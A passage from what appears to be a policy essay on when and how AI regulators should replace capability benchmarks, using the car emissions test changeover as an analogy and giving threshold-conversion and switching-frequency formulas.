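new target = old target × (result on new test / result on old test).

Suppose a manufacturer has an old target of 95 grams per kilometre, and its cars average 95 on the old test and 114 on the new one, so its new target is 114. If it can push the new result up to 120 during the changeover, its target becomes 120. The next year it can test the same cars normally, get 114, and be 5% below its target without having improved the cars.

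The ICCT was concerned about this and recommended that regulators watch the ratio between the two results closely and, if a manufacturer had inflated it on purpose, lower that manufacturer's target from 2021. AI developers usually want low scores on a test that triggers legal duties, but during a changeover, a developer whose older model served as the reference could get an easier threshold by inflating that model's score on the new test.

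The Öko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* had warned that a change of test would not guarantee effective regulation, and ICCT (2017) had called for official measurements of cars on the road. The next edition, ICCT (2019), reported a new regulation that required fuel consumption meters in new cars. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2026) used data from about eight million cars with such meters. These data let regulators watch the gap between official and real-world CO2 values grow without relying on drivers who volunteer their records.

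### Planning the change

An AI regulator can run the old and new tests side by side for a while. This is cheap for benchmarks. In the invented budget, a second set of six benchmarks for 40 models would cost another $240,000 a year. It also produces the data needed to convert one scale into the other, for which the simplest formula is

new threshold = m₂ + s₂ × (old threshold − m₁) / s₁,

where m₁ and s₁ are the average and standard deviation of the models' scores on the old test, and m₂ and s₂ are those on the new one. If the old scores average 62% with a standard deviation of 8, an old threshold of 70% is one standard deviation above average. If the new scores average 40% with a standard deviation of 12, the equivalent threshold is 52%.

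The threshold on the new test can be set to keep the stricter class about the same size, but some of the models in it will change. Suppose the scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.88 and follow a joint normal distribution. About three in ten of the models above the old threshold would then fall below the new one, and about as many others would take their place. Some of those changes would be corrections, since the new test is supposed to be better, but companies whose models moved into the stricter class would want an explanation.

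A regulator could ease the change by studying, during the first year, any model that either the old or the new test flags. Of 40 models, it would study about eight instead of six. It could wait until the end of that year to impose new legal duties based on the new test alone.

Under Hobbhahn and colleagues' method, the regulator can run the reference model on the new benchmarks and use its score as the threshold, so it needs no such formula. This is simpler, but the threshold depends on the strengths and weaknesses of one model. Using several reference models would make the threshold more stable and harder for any one developer to game. The regulator would also need continued access to the old models, which companies often withdraw.

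Exemptions for existing products make a change less disruptive, but their length matters. Car types already on sale had an extra year before the new test applied to them. The Digital Omnibus is much more generous to high-risk AI. A company that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the new rules apply can keep selling that type, generally with no fixed end date, unless the design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to rush products out in November 2027 and then avoid improving them.

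A temporary exemption for general-purpose models already on the market seems reasonable when a revised threshold only changes which models fall into the stricter class. It makes much less sense when a better test reveals a danger that the old one missed, because time on the market does not make a model safer.

An expiry date on a benchmark can force a regulator to make a decision it would otherwise postpone. For example, the benchmark might lapse after a year unless the regulator confirms that it still distinguishes among the leading models. If it lapsed before a replacement existed, companies would have duties but no accepted way to check whether those duties applied to them, so the law needs a fallback. In the EU, the compute threshold could be that fallback, because the presumption based on it remains in force whether or not the Commission has adopted any benchmarks.

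### How often to switch

Changing too often wastes money and makes results hard to compare from year to year, while changing too rarely leaves the regulator with a test that no longer predicts much. A simple calculation shows how to balance the two. Let S be the cost of switching, including the work that companies have to do. Let w be the amount by which the yearly cost of wrong decisions grows with each year the test remains in use. If the regulator switches every T years, its average yearly cost is

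S/T + wT/2,

which is lowest when

T = √(2S/w).

If a new benchmark costs $3 million and the yearly cost of wrong decisions grows by $6 million a year, the regulator should switch every year. Switching every six months would make sense only if that cost grew by $24 million a year. Existing public benchmarks are much cheaper to adopt. If a switch costs $200,000, switching every six months makes sense once the yearly cost of wrong decisions grows by $1.6 million a year. The schedule that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose is therefore much easier to justify for a basket of public benchmarks than for tests that the regulator has to commission.

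Nobody has measured w for AI, and an old test does harm that is hard to express in money. The ICCT argued that the growing gap in car emissions had undermined public confidence in manufacturers' claims and made competition unfair, because the gap was larger for some manufacturers than for others. An AI benchmark would have the same effect if some developers prepared for it more thoroughly than others.

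Even without an exact value of w, a regulator can notice that a test is wearing out by comparing its forecasts with what happens after release, much as the fuel meters let regulators do for cars. For a test that forecasts how often models misbehave, the regulator could announce that it will start building a replacement if the forecasts are wrong by more than a factor of two for two releases in a row. That may take a year or more, so the limit should be low enough that the old test is still usable in the meantime.
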